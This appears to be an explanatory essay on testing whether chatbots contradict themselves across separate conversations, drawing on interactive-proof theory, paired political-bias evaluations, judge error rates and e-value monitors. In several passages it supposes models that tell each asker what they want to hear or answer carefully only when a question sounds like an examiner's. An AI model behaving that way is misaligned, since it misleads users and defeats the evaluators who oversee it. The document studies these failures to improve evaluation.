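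Forcing the provers to answer from a single fixed set of answers lets the verifier check much more. With one prover, a fast verifier can check answers to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. With two or more, it can also check problems whose written solutions would be exponentially long, while reading only a tiny part of the solution. Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination extends debate in the same way if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

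But the inspector's simple method would be very slow. If the timetable had a million pairs of neighbours and only one pair shared a day, a random round of questions might expose the clash only once in two million attempts. In more efficient proofs, the provers answer from a longer, redundant version of the solution, in which even one mistake affects a large share of the answers. The verifier then has to check that the answers have this form. Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques* that one such check is reliable.

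### Testing a billion answers with three questions

The simplest check of this kind is the linearity test, which comes from Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Take a function $f$ that answers 0 or 1 to every string of 30 zeros and ones, of which there are about a billion. The function is linear if it always adds up the digits in certain fixed positions and reports whether the total is even (0) or odd (1). To test this, pick two strings $x$ and $y$ at random and check whether

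$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y)$$

where all sums are taken digit by digit and $1+1=0$. For example, suppose a function on three-digit strings adds the first and third digits. It gives 0 for 101 and 1 for 110. The sum of these strings is 011, for which it gives 1, so the test passes.

A linear function passes every time. More usefully, a function that nearly always passes must be nearly linear. If the test fails for 1% of random pairs, some linear function agrees with $f$ on at least 99% of all strings. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove a weaker bound of 98% but mention the sharper one.

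The proof of the sharper bound is short. For each linear function $\ell$, let $c_\ell$ be the share of strings on which $f$ agrees with $\ell$ minus the share on which it disagrees. If $f$ disagrees with its closest linear function on a share $d$ of the strings, the largest of these numbers is $1-2d$. A standard calculation, called Fourier analysis, shows that the squares of all the $c_\ell$ add up to 1 and that the test fails with probability $\tfrac12\big(1-\sum_\ell c_\ell^3\big)$. Replacing one factor in each cube with the largest $c_\ell$ can only increase the sum, so

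$$\sum_\ell c_\ell^3 \;\le\; (1-2d)\sum_\ell c_\ell^2 \;=\; 1-2d$$

The failure rate is therefore at least $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2d)\big) = d$.

So if $f$ differed from every linear function on more than 1% of strings, it would pass 500 independent tests in a row less than 1% of the time. Those tests need only 1,500 answers out of a billion. The verifier doesn't have to know which linear function to expect, but passing doesn't show that the linear function is the right one, because coherent answers can still be false.

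The three questions must go to copies that can't see each other's answers, because a respondent who saw all three questions could answer the first two at random and give the sum of those answers as the third. It would pass every time without following any fixed function. Each string is also completely random when seen alone, so a copy can't tell whether it has $x$, $y$ or their sum.

The guarantee still holds when the answers are somewhat random, which matters for chatbots. If copies answer independently and with the same probabilities, the squares add up to at most 1 instead of exactly 1, and the argument still works for low failure rates. The distance $d$ is then the chance that a random answer to a random string differs from the closest linear function's value on that string.

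### What carries over to chatbots

Questions about carpets have no known structure comparable to that of the linearity test. In that test, each string belongs to about a billion possible checks, so a wrong answer in one place conflicts with answers almost everywhere. A question about a stain may have declared relations with only a few other questions, and even checking every pair of answers can miss a contradiction among three.

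There is a basic limit to what questioning can prove when answers depend on human judgement. Suppose a model claims that an arbitrator would side with the tenant in every one of a billion possible disputes. If the arbitrator's decisions follow no pattern, the other cases give no clue to a single exception, and a verifier who can look up only a few decisions will almost certainly miss it. Fortnow and colleagues use a similar construction to show that several isolated provers can't always convince a verifier of such a claim. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) show that interactive proofs fail in this way for almost every possible set of random answers, and extend their results to several provers.

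Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the limit by having two debaters compete, since an opponent that can identify an exception can point it out. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that one model may be more capable than the other and that both may be untruthful. It instead offers proofs with a single prover, but these need either a conclusion that still holds when a small share of the judgements are wrong or judgements that follow a simple algebraic formula. Some deposit disputes may meet the first condition, for example if the outcome depends on many small pieces of evidence, but it is hard to see how verdicts on carpets could meet the second.

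The linearity test also needs *freely chosen questions*. Its 1% figure applies when every possible string is equally likely to be drawn, but nobody can sample all possible conversations about housing that way. A tester who writes prompts from a template learns only about similar prompts. Even if a model answered 99% of those prompts consistently, the remaining 1% could include most of the close disputes, where landlords and tenants are most likely to need advice.

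Because the copies have *shared weights*, training can teach them all the same false story, much as suspects rehearse an alibi, even though the copies can't exchange messages. The theory of isolated provers allows for this, because it covers claims for which every possible false story fails under the right questions. A false verdict on the carpet may hold up under any questioning. If every copy has learned that three-year-old stains are always the tenant's fault, a thousand copies will all give matching answers. Cross-examination works best on a model that improvises, such as a debater that chooses a meaning to suit the moment.

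The chatbot in the deposit dispute can also contradict itself without improvising. Each prompt shows what its writer hopes to hear, so two isolated copies can give contradictory answers by following the same fixed policy of telling the writer just that.

Finally, *the wording of a prompt may reveal the check*. No string in the linearity test shows its role, but a question such as "Does 'damage' include ordinary wear?" sounds more like an examiner's than a tenant's. A model could learn to give one careful definition whenever someone asks for it and still use the word loosely in ordinary advice. All copies would then give the same definition, while the landlord and the tenant still got opposite verdicts. To detect this, a tester would have to compare the definitions with answers to prompts that the model could not tell from those of real landlords and tenants.

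## What an evaluation across episodes needs

A tester who questions isolated copies of a model will find a contradiction only by asking the right questions and noticing when the replies conflict. To measure how often a chatbot contradicts itself, a developer has to do this thousands of times, which requires six things.

1. *Declared relations with permitted exceptions.* The tester states these before seeing any answers, for example that the landlord and the tenant must get the same verdict unless they report different facts.
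2. *A way to find or generate related episodes.* The tester needs both the landlord's episode and the tenant's.
3. *A comparison of enough answers at once.* Two answers are enough for the carpet, but some sets of answers conflict only as a whole.
4. *A contradiction judge with known error rates.* Whoever compares the answers, whether a person or a model, will miss some conflicts and flag some harmless differences. The tester has to know how many.
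5. *A baseline for random variation.* The tester needs to know how often the model's answers conflict when one person asks the same question again.
6. *A measure of severity.* A plain count gives a disagreement about keeping receipts the same weight as one about whether a tenant has to move out.

The tester should also report how often the model declined to answer, since refusals can hide contradictions.

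### A working case

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large test that already grades answers in pairs to check whether a model helps people on opposite sides of American political questions equally well.

The technical notes, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explain how the company built the pairs. It began with 60 broad categories, such as abortion and police reform, and drew 150 topics from them, each with two opposing positions. It then combined every topic with nine kinds of task, such as arguing for a position, listing the research that supports it or telling a funny story in its favour, to make 1,350 pairs of prompts. Because the company wrote both halves of each pair, it didn't have to search for related episodes.

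The model answers the two prompts separately. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both answers and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50%. The grader assesses arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations on coverage, clarity and accuracy.

The pass rate across pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic regards the first four as about equal.

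A pair grade can detect faults that a grade of either answer alone can't. Anthropic's example is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. The bullet points might be a good answer, and a grader who saw only them would have no reason to mark them down. A model that refuses one side in 10% of pairs and a model that refuses both sides in 5% of pairs each refuse 5% of prompts, but only the first treats the sides unequally. A pair grade can distinguish these two models, but Anthropic's refusal score can't, because it grades each answer alone and then averages.

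However, a model can treat both sides equally and still contradict itself. The landlord and the tenant got equally courteous, detailed and practical replies, so this grader would probably rate them similarly helpful and pass the pair. Some of the 1,350 pairs ask for the model's opinion, such as whether it would support a policy. A model that warmly endorsed both a policy and its opposite could still pass.

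A coherent model can also fail. Suppose most of the research on a question supports one side. If two users each ask what research supports their side, an accurate model will have more to offer one of them, and the grader may prefer that answer. To test for coherence, a developer could reuse these answers and also ask the grader whether all the factual claims in both could be true together.

Anthropic has kept using the test. Earlier in 2026, its *Election safeguards update* reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without hidden instructions, against 94.9% for Mythos 5, so failed pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. The gain came from funny stories that argue for a position and from requests to convince the user. It did not come from declining to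 answer more often, since refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from an automated news site, reports that Anthropic announced a score of 99% for three newer models in October. The site also tested two Claude models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, using a judge model from another company, and they passed 34 to 36 of them. That test is weak support, since a model that failed 8% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 36.

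### Finding both halves

A developer who reviews real conversations has to find pairs instead of writing them. If reviewers read a random 1% of episodes, they have a 1 in 100 chance of reading the landlord's and the same chance of reading the tenant's, so the chance of reading both is 1 in 10,000. For a conflict that takes three episodes to see, the chance is one in a million.

Suppose a chatbot handles a million such disputes in a year, with one conversation for each side, and gives conflicting verdicts in 1% of them. A random 1% sample would contain 20,000 episodes but only about 100 complete pairs, of which about one would conflict. Reviewers would have to recognise those 100 pairs among roughly 200 million possible pairings of the episodes they had read. If they could sample 10,000 complete pairs instead, they would read the same number of episodes and see about 100 conflicts.

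With complete pairs, the number needed depends on how rare failures are. If a share $f$ of pairs fail, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ pairs is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of pairs fail ($f$ = 1%), a tester needs 299 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the judge misses a tenth of the failures, the tester needs 332 pairs. If only 0.1% of pairs fail, the tester needs 2,995 even with a perfect judge.

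These figures hold only if each pair is drawn independently from the disputes the tester cares about. Three hundred versions of one dispute about a carpet would reveal little about disputes over gardens or broken boilers. In Anthropic's test, nine pairs share each topic, so its 1,350 pairs provide less information than 1,350 unrelated pairs would.

### Written pairs and real conversations

| Source of pairs | Do the facts match? | Which questions does it cover? | Risk to privacy |
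|---|---|---|---|
| The tester writes both prompts | Yes | Those the tester thinks of | None |
| The tester rewrites a real prompt from the other side | Mostly | Real ones, on one side | Some |
| The developer links two users' conversations | Only if their accounts agree | Real ones, where both sides asked | High |
| The developer counts verdicts over many conversations | Unknown | Real ones | Low, if the groups are large |

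Written pairs give the tester the most control. The tester can keep the carpet the same and change only who is asking, so a conflict can't come from different facts. But the prompts are less realistic. Real users ramble, leave out the carpet's age and add a photograph, and a model may answer tidy prompts more carefully than theirs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* prioritizes realism by using prompts meant to represent how people use ChatGPT, including everyday social topics as well as explicit policy questions. It measures bias along several axes. Prompts typical of real use don't come in matched opposites, so a tester who wants to compare the two sides still has to write the missing half of each pair.

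Testers can compromise by writing prompts based on patterns in real use. Anthropic did this for a separate test of 600 election prompts, although each is graded alone. For disputes, a tester could take a landlord's real message, with permission and without names, and write the tenant's version. ELEPHANT did much the same with public forum posts, and the audit of its rewrites shows why someone has to check that they keep the facts.

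Linking real conversations would show what happened to a particular landlord and tenant. But the developer would need something like a name or address to match them, and the match itself would reveal that two people were in a dispute and had both sought advice. The developer could hardly act on the result either, because telling the tenant that the landlord had received a different answer would reveal that the landlord had asked. An automated system could compare the conversations without anyone reading them, but it would still have to store and search private records for a purpose neither user had in mind.

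Counting over many conversations avoids most of this. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic used an internal analysis tool to study 250,000 conversations from one week and published only overall shares. About 5.75% of American conversations on its consumer app touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests to be told how to vote made up about 0.01%, or at most about 25 conversations in the sample, so it is unlikely that two of them concerned the same contest from opposite sides.

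The shares also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure. A test set built around famous national issues would miss these contests, where conflicting answers could matter more because voters have few other sources.

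Counts could also reveal differences in verdicts. A program might label each deposit conversation with the asker's role, the kind of damage and the verdict, delete the text, and report counts only for groups of at least 100 people. If the chatbot blamed the tenant in 60% of landlords' conversations and 30% of tenants', the tester could use that gap to choose which written pairs to try next. The gap would not prove favouritism, because landlords may write in about worse stains. The minimum group size protects users, but it also means that testers cannot use the counts to find a contradiction between the answers given to one landlord and one tenant.

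### How good the judge has to be

A judge, human or automated, then has to decide which pairs conflict. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pairs (0.1%) conflict, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. It flags 90 real conflicts and 999 pairs that don't conflict, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The table shows how this share changes with the conflict rate and the false-flag rate when the judge always catches 90% of conflicts.

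| Pairs that conflict | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |

A second, independent check of every flag would help a lot. If it had the same error rates, it would keep 81 real conflicts and about 10 false alarms. But asking the same model again is not an independent check, because it will probably get the same pairs wrong.

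A tester who only wants the overall rate can correct for the judge's mistakes. If the judge flags a share $F$ of all pairs, catches a share $s$ of conflicts and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the rest, the true conflict rate is

$$r = \frac{F - a}{s - a}$$

Here $F$ is 1.089%, which gives the correct $r$ = 0.1%. When conflicts are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's false-alarm rate. If that rate were 1.089% instead of 1%, the judge would flag just as many pairs even if none of them conflicted. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 pairs known to be harmless.

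Anthropic's checks on its political grader show how far current practice is from that. Anthropic compared graders on a sample of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while people who did a similar task agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could occur by chance because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82%. Anthropic therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance as Mancoridis and Hitzig's scores do. Kappa was 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between the two Claude models.

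The graders' results differed most for Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral and helpful but never did what the user had asked, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Graders that disagree on 8% of pairs can show that Llama 4 is less even-handed than the others, but they cannot reliably distinguish a score of 98% from one of 99%. Even when two graders agree, they may be making the same mistake.

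The form of the question can also change a judge's verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using a simplified set of 57 rules that OpenAI had written for its own models. The judges had to say whether each conversation broke each rule, once with the rule in its own prompt and once with all 57 rules in a single prompt.

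Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts when the judge had the whole set of rules instead of just one, and the judges were nearly always more lenient with the whole set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 had only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found that the chatbot had broken it. When Haiku had the whole set, it found no violations.

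Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the one its separate verdicts imply. A judge that finds any single rule broken should find the set broken. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57. Some of that increase would occur even if the surrounding rules had no influence on the verdicts. A judge with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each rule would raise at least one false flag in 44% of harmless conversations when it judged 57 rules separately. The change in verdicts on individual rules is therefore better evidence of that influence.

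Telling the judge to go through the rules one by one did not reliably reduce inconsistency. When the prompt required a written verdict on every rule, inconsistency fell for three judges and rose for two. Training worked better. The researchers recorded the separate verdicts of one judge, Gemma-4-31B, on each rule, then rewarded it when its verdict on the whole set matched what those verdicts implied. As in Irpan and colleagues' training, one side of the comparison was fixed in advance. On new conversations, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so the improvement did not come from shifting the single-rule verdicts used as the standard.

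Rewriting the rules also helped, with no change to the judge. An automatic procedure looked for ambiguous cases and revised the wording. The two best revisions added explicit priorities among the rules. With them, about a fifth of the conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% went from consistent to inconsistent.

These results don't show which verdict was right. The lenient verdicts might be missed violations, or the separate ones might be too strict because the judge lacked the context that made an exception reasonable. Liao and colleagues accept that training in the other direction would have been equally valid. A measured error rate holds only for the prompt used to measure it. In a contradiction test, a tester could save money by asking a judge to check a pair of answers for conflicting verdicts, laws, figures and promises in one prompt, but the judge may then miss conflicts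 that it would catch if asked about each separately.

### Chance and severity

The baseline for random variation is easy to measure. Suppose the tester collects five answers to each prompt, and "ordinary wear" is the verdict in one of the landlord's answers and four of the tenant's. Comparing each of the landlord's answers with each of the tenant's gives 25 comparisons, of which 17 conflict, or 68%. Comparing each person's answers with one another gives 20 comparisons, of which 8 conflict, so the baseline is 40%. The difference of 28 percentage points estimates the effect of who asked. The estimate is rough with only five answers per prompt, so the tester would average it over a few hundred disputes.

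Anthropic warns that its scores may vary between runs by more than the stated margins, because each run produces new answers. Here too, the grader could provide a baseline by comparing two answers to the *same* political prompt and reporting how often it prefers one. If it did so in 4% of cases, a model that failed 5% of opposing pairs would show hardly any sign of favouring a side.

Severity is the least developed of the six requirements. Arbitrage profit is a natural measure of severity for forecasts, but verdicts have no equivalent. A tester might consider how definite the two answers were, how much money or harm was at stake, and whether the people could undo what they did on the advice. For example, a landlord who wrongly keeps £40 can repay it, but a tenant who gives up a flat after bad advice about an eviction notice may not get it back. How much weight to give each factor is a value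 judgement, so the tester should set the weights before seeing the results.

Anthropic's political score has no such scale. A pair fails whether the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of 49% or 1%, and every topic counts equally. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter in public debate.

### Raising an alarm as answers arrive

A test before release covers one version of a model on one day. Companies update their chatbots often, so a developer may also want to run new pairs every day and raise an alarm if contradictions become more common. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this because they assume that the tester checks the results once, after a number of pairs chosen in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which 37.6% of studies produced a false positive when researchers checked the results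 100 times and stopped at the first one below the usual 5% threshold.

E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong, so a high score is evidence that something is. Suppose the developer can tolerate conflicts in 1% of pairs and would be alarmed by 3%. The score starts at 1. Each conflict multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each pair without a conflict multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is

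$$0.01 \times 3 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{0.97}{0.99} = 1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however long the monitoring goes on and however often anyone looks. The developer can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and accept a 5% risk of a false one. Three conflicts in the first 17 pairs would be enough. If the true rate were 3%, the alarm would come after roughly 250 pairs on average.

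The calculation has to account for the judge's mistakes. A judge that catches 90% of conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of other pairs would flag 1.89% of all pairs at the tolerable conflict rate and 3.67% at the alarming one. Each flag then multiplies the score by only 1.94, and the alarm takes about twice as long to go off as it would with a perfect judge.

Multiplying the factors from pairs that share an episode can also overstate the evidence. Suppose a tester compares one odd answer to a landlord with answers to ten tenants and finds ten conflicts. Multiplying by 3 ten times would raise the score to 59,049 because of a single bad answer. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the average of several e-values is still a valid e-value even when they depend on each other. The tester can therefore average the ten into one factor of 3 and multiply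 only between unrelated disputes.

Kotawala designed a monitor of this kind for linked forecasts. Its score tracks the squared distance between the forecasts and the nearest coherent set, minus an allowance for chance. For $m$ questions with $K$ sampled answers each, the allowance is $m/(4K)$, which assumes that the answers vary as much as coin tosses. This cautious assumption guards against false alarms but makes the monitor insensitive. With four outcomes and the eight samples used in Kotawala's experiments, the score can grow only if the forecast probabilities typically add up to a total more than 70 percentage points away from 100%. To detect a steady distance of 0.118, the average in the main experiment, the monitor would need at least 72 samples per question. When a set of forecasts looks incoherent, the system can log it for a person to review, replace it with the nearest coherent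 set, or refuse to act.

Related monitors have worked on other tasks. *E-valuator* (2025) tracks an AI agent's progress and raises an alarm when a run seems likely to fail. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on every dataset tested. A rival method that relied on the exact theorem exceeded the limit on two of three datasets, probably because it had to estimate the probabilities that the theorem takes as known. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports that setting the alarm level from a sample of past runs makes the guarantee highly probable rather than certain, but helps the monitor catch more failures.

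*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed such detectors on real streams of forecasts, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. The mathematics was sound, but the data did not meet its assumptions. A chatbot's conversations could easily violate them too, for example when a news story prompts thousands of similar questions in one day. The harm in the study came from the automatic response to the alarms. The paper recommends planning a response that does little damage if an alarm is false, counting alarms on data known to be clean, and checking how much successive results depend on each other.

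### What developers can do now

A developer could meet most of the requirements today, before release, for a narrow subject. It could use 3,000 written deposit disputes, each told by both sides, and collect five answers to each prompt. That makes 30,000 answers, which is few compared with the million tasks in Reflection AI's training. If a judge with the error rates above compared one pair of answers from each dispute, and 1% of those pairs conflicted, it would raise about 57 flags, 27 of them correct. Two housing lawyers could read all the flagged pairs in a day or two. The remaining answers would supply the baseline. The lawyers could also write the relation and its exceptions, and grade how serious each conflict was.

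Larger groups of answers are harder to check because someone first has to turn the housing advice into separate claims that a solver or a language model can compare. Mistakes in that step add to the judge's own errors.

The biggest gap is in evaluating released chatbots. Developers can count what people ask without compromising anyone's privacy, and they can continuously monitor answers to pairs of prompts written for testing. But they have no good way to learn how often two real people on opposite sides of the same dispute received conflicting answers. If such conflicts are as rare as one pair in a thousand, current judges would also raise far more false alarms than they would find real conflicts.
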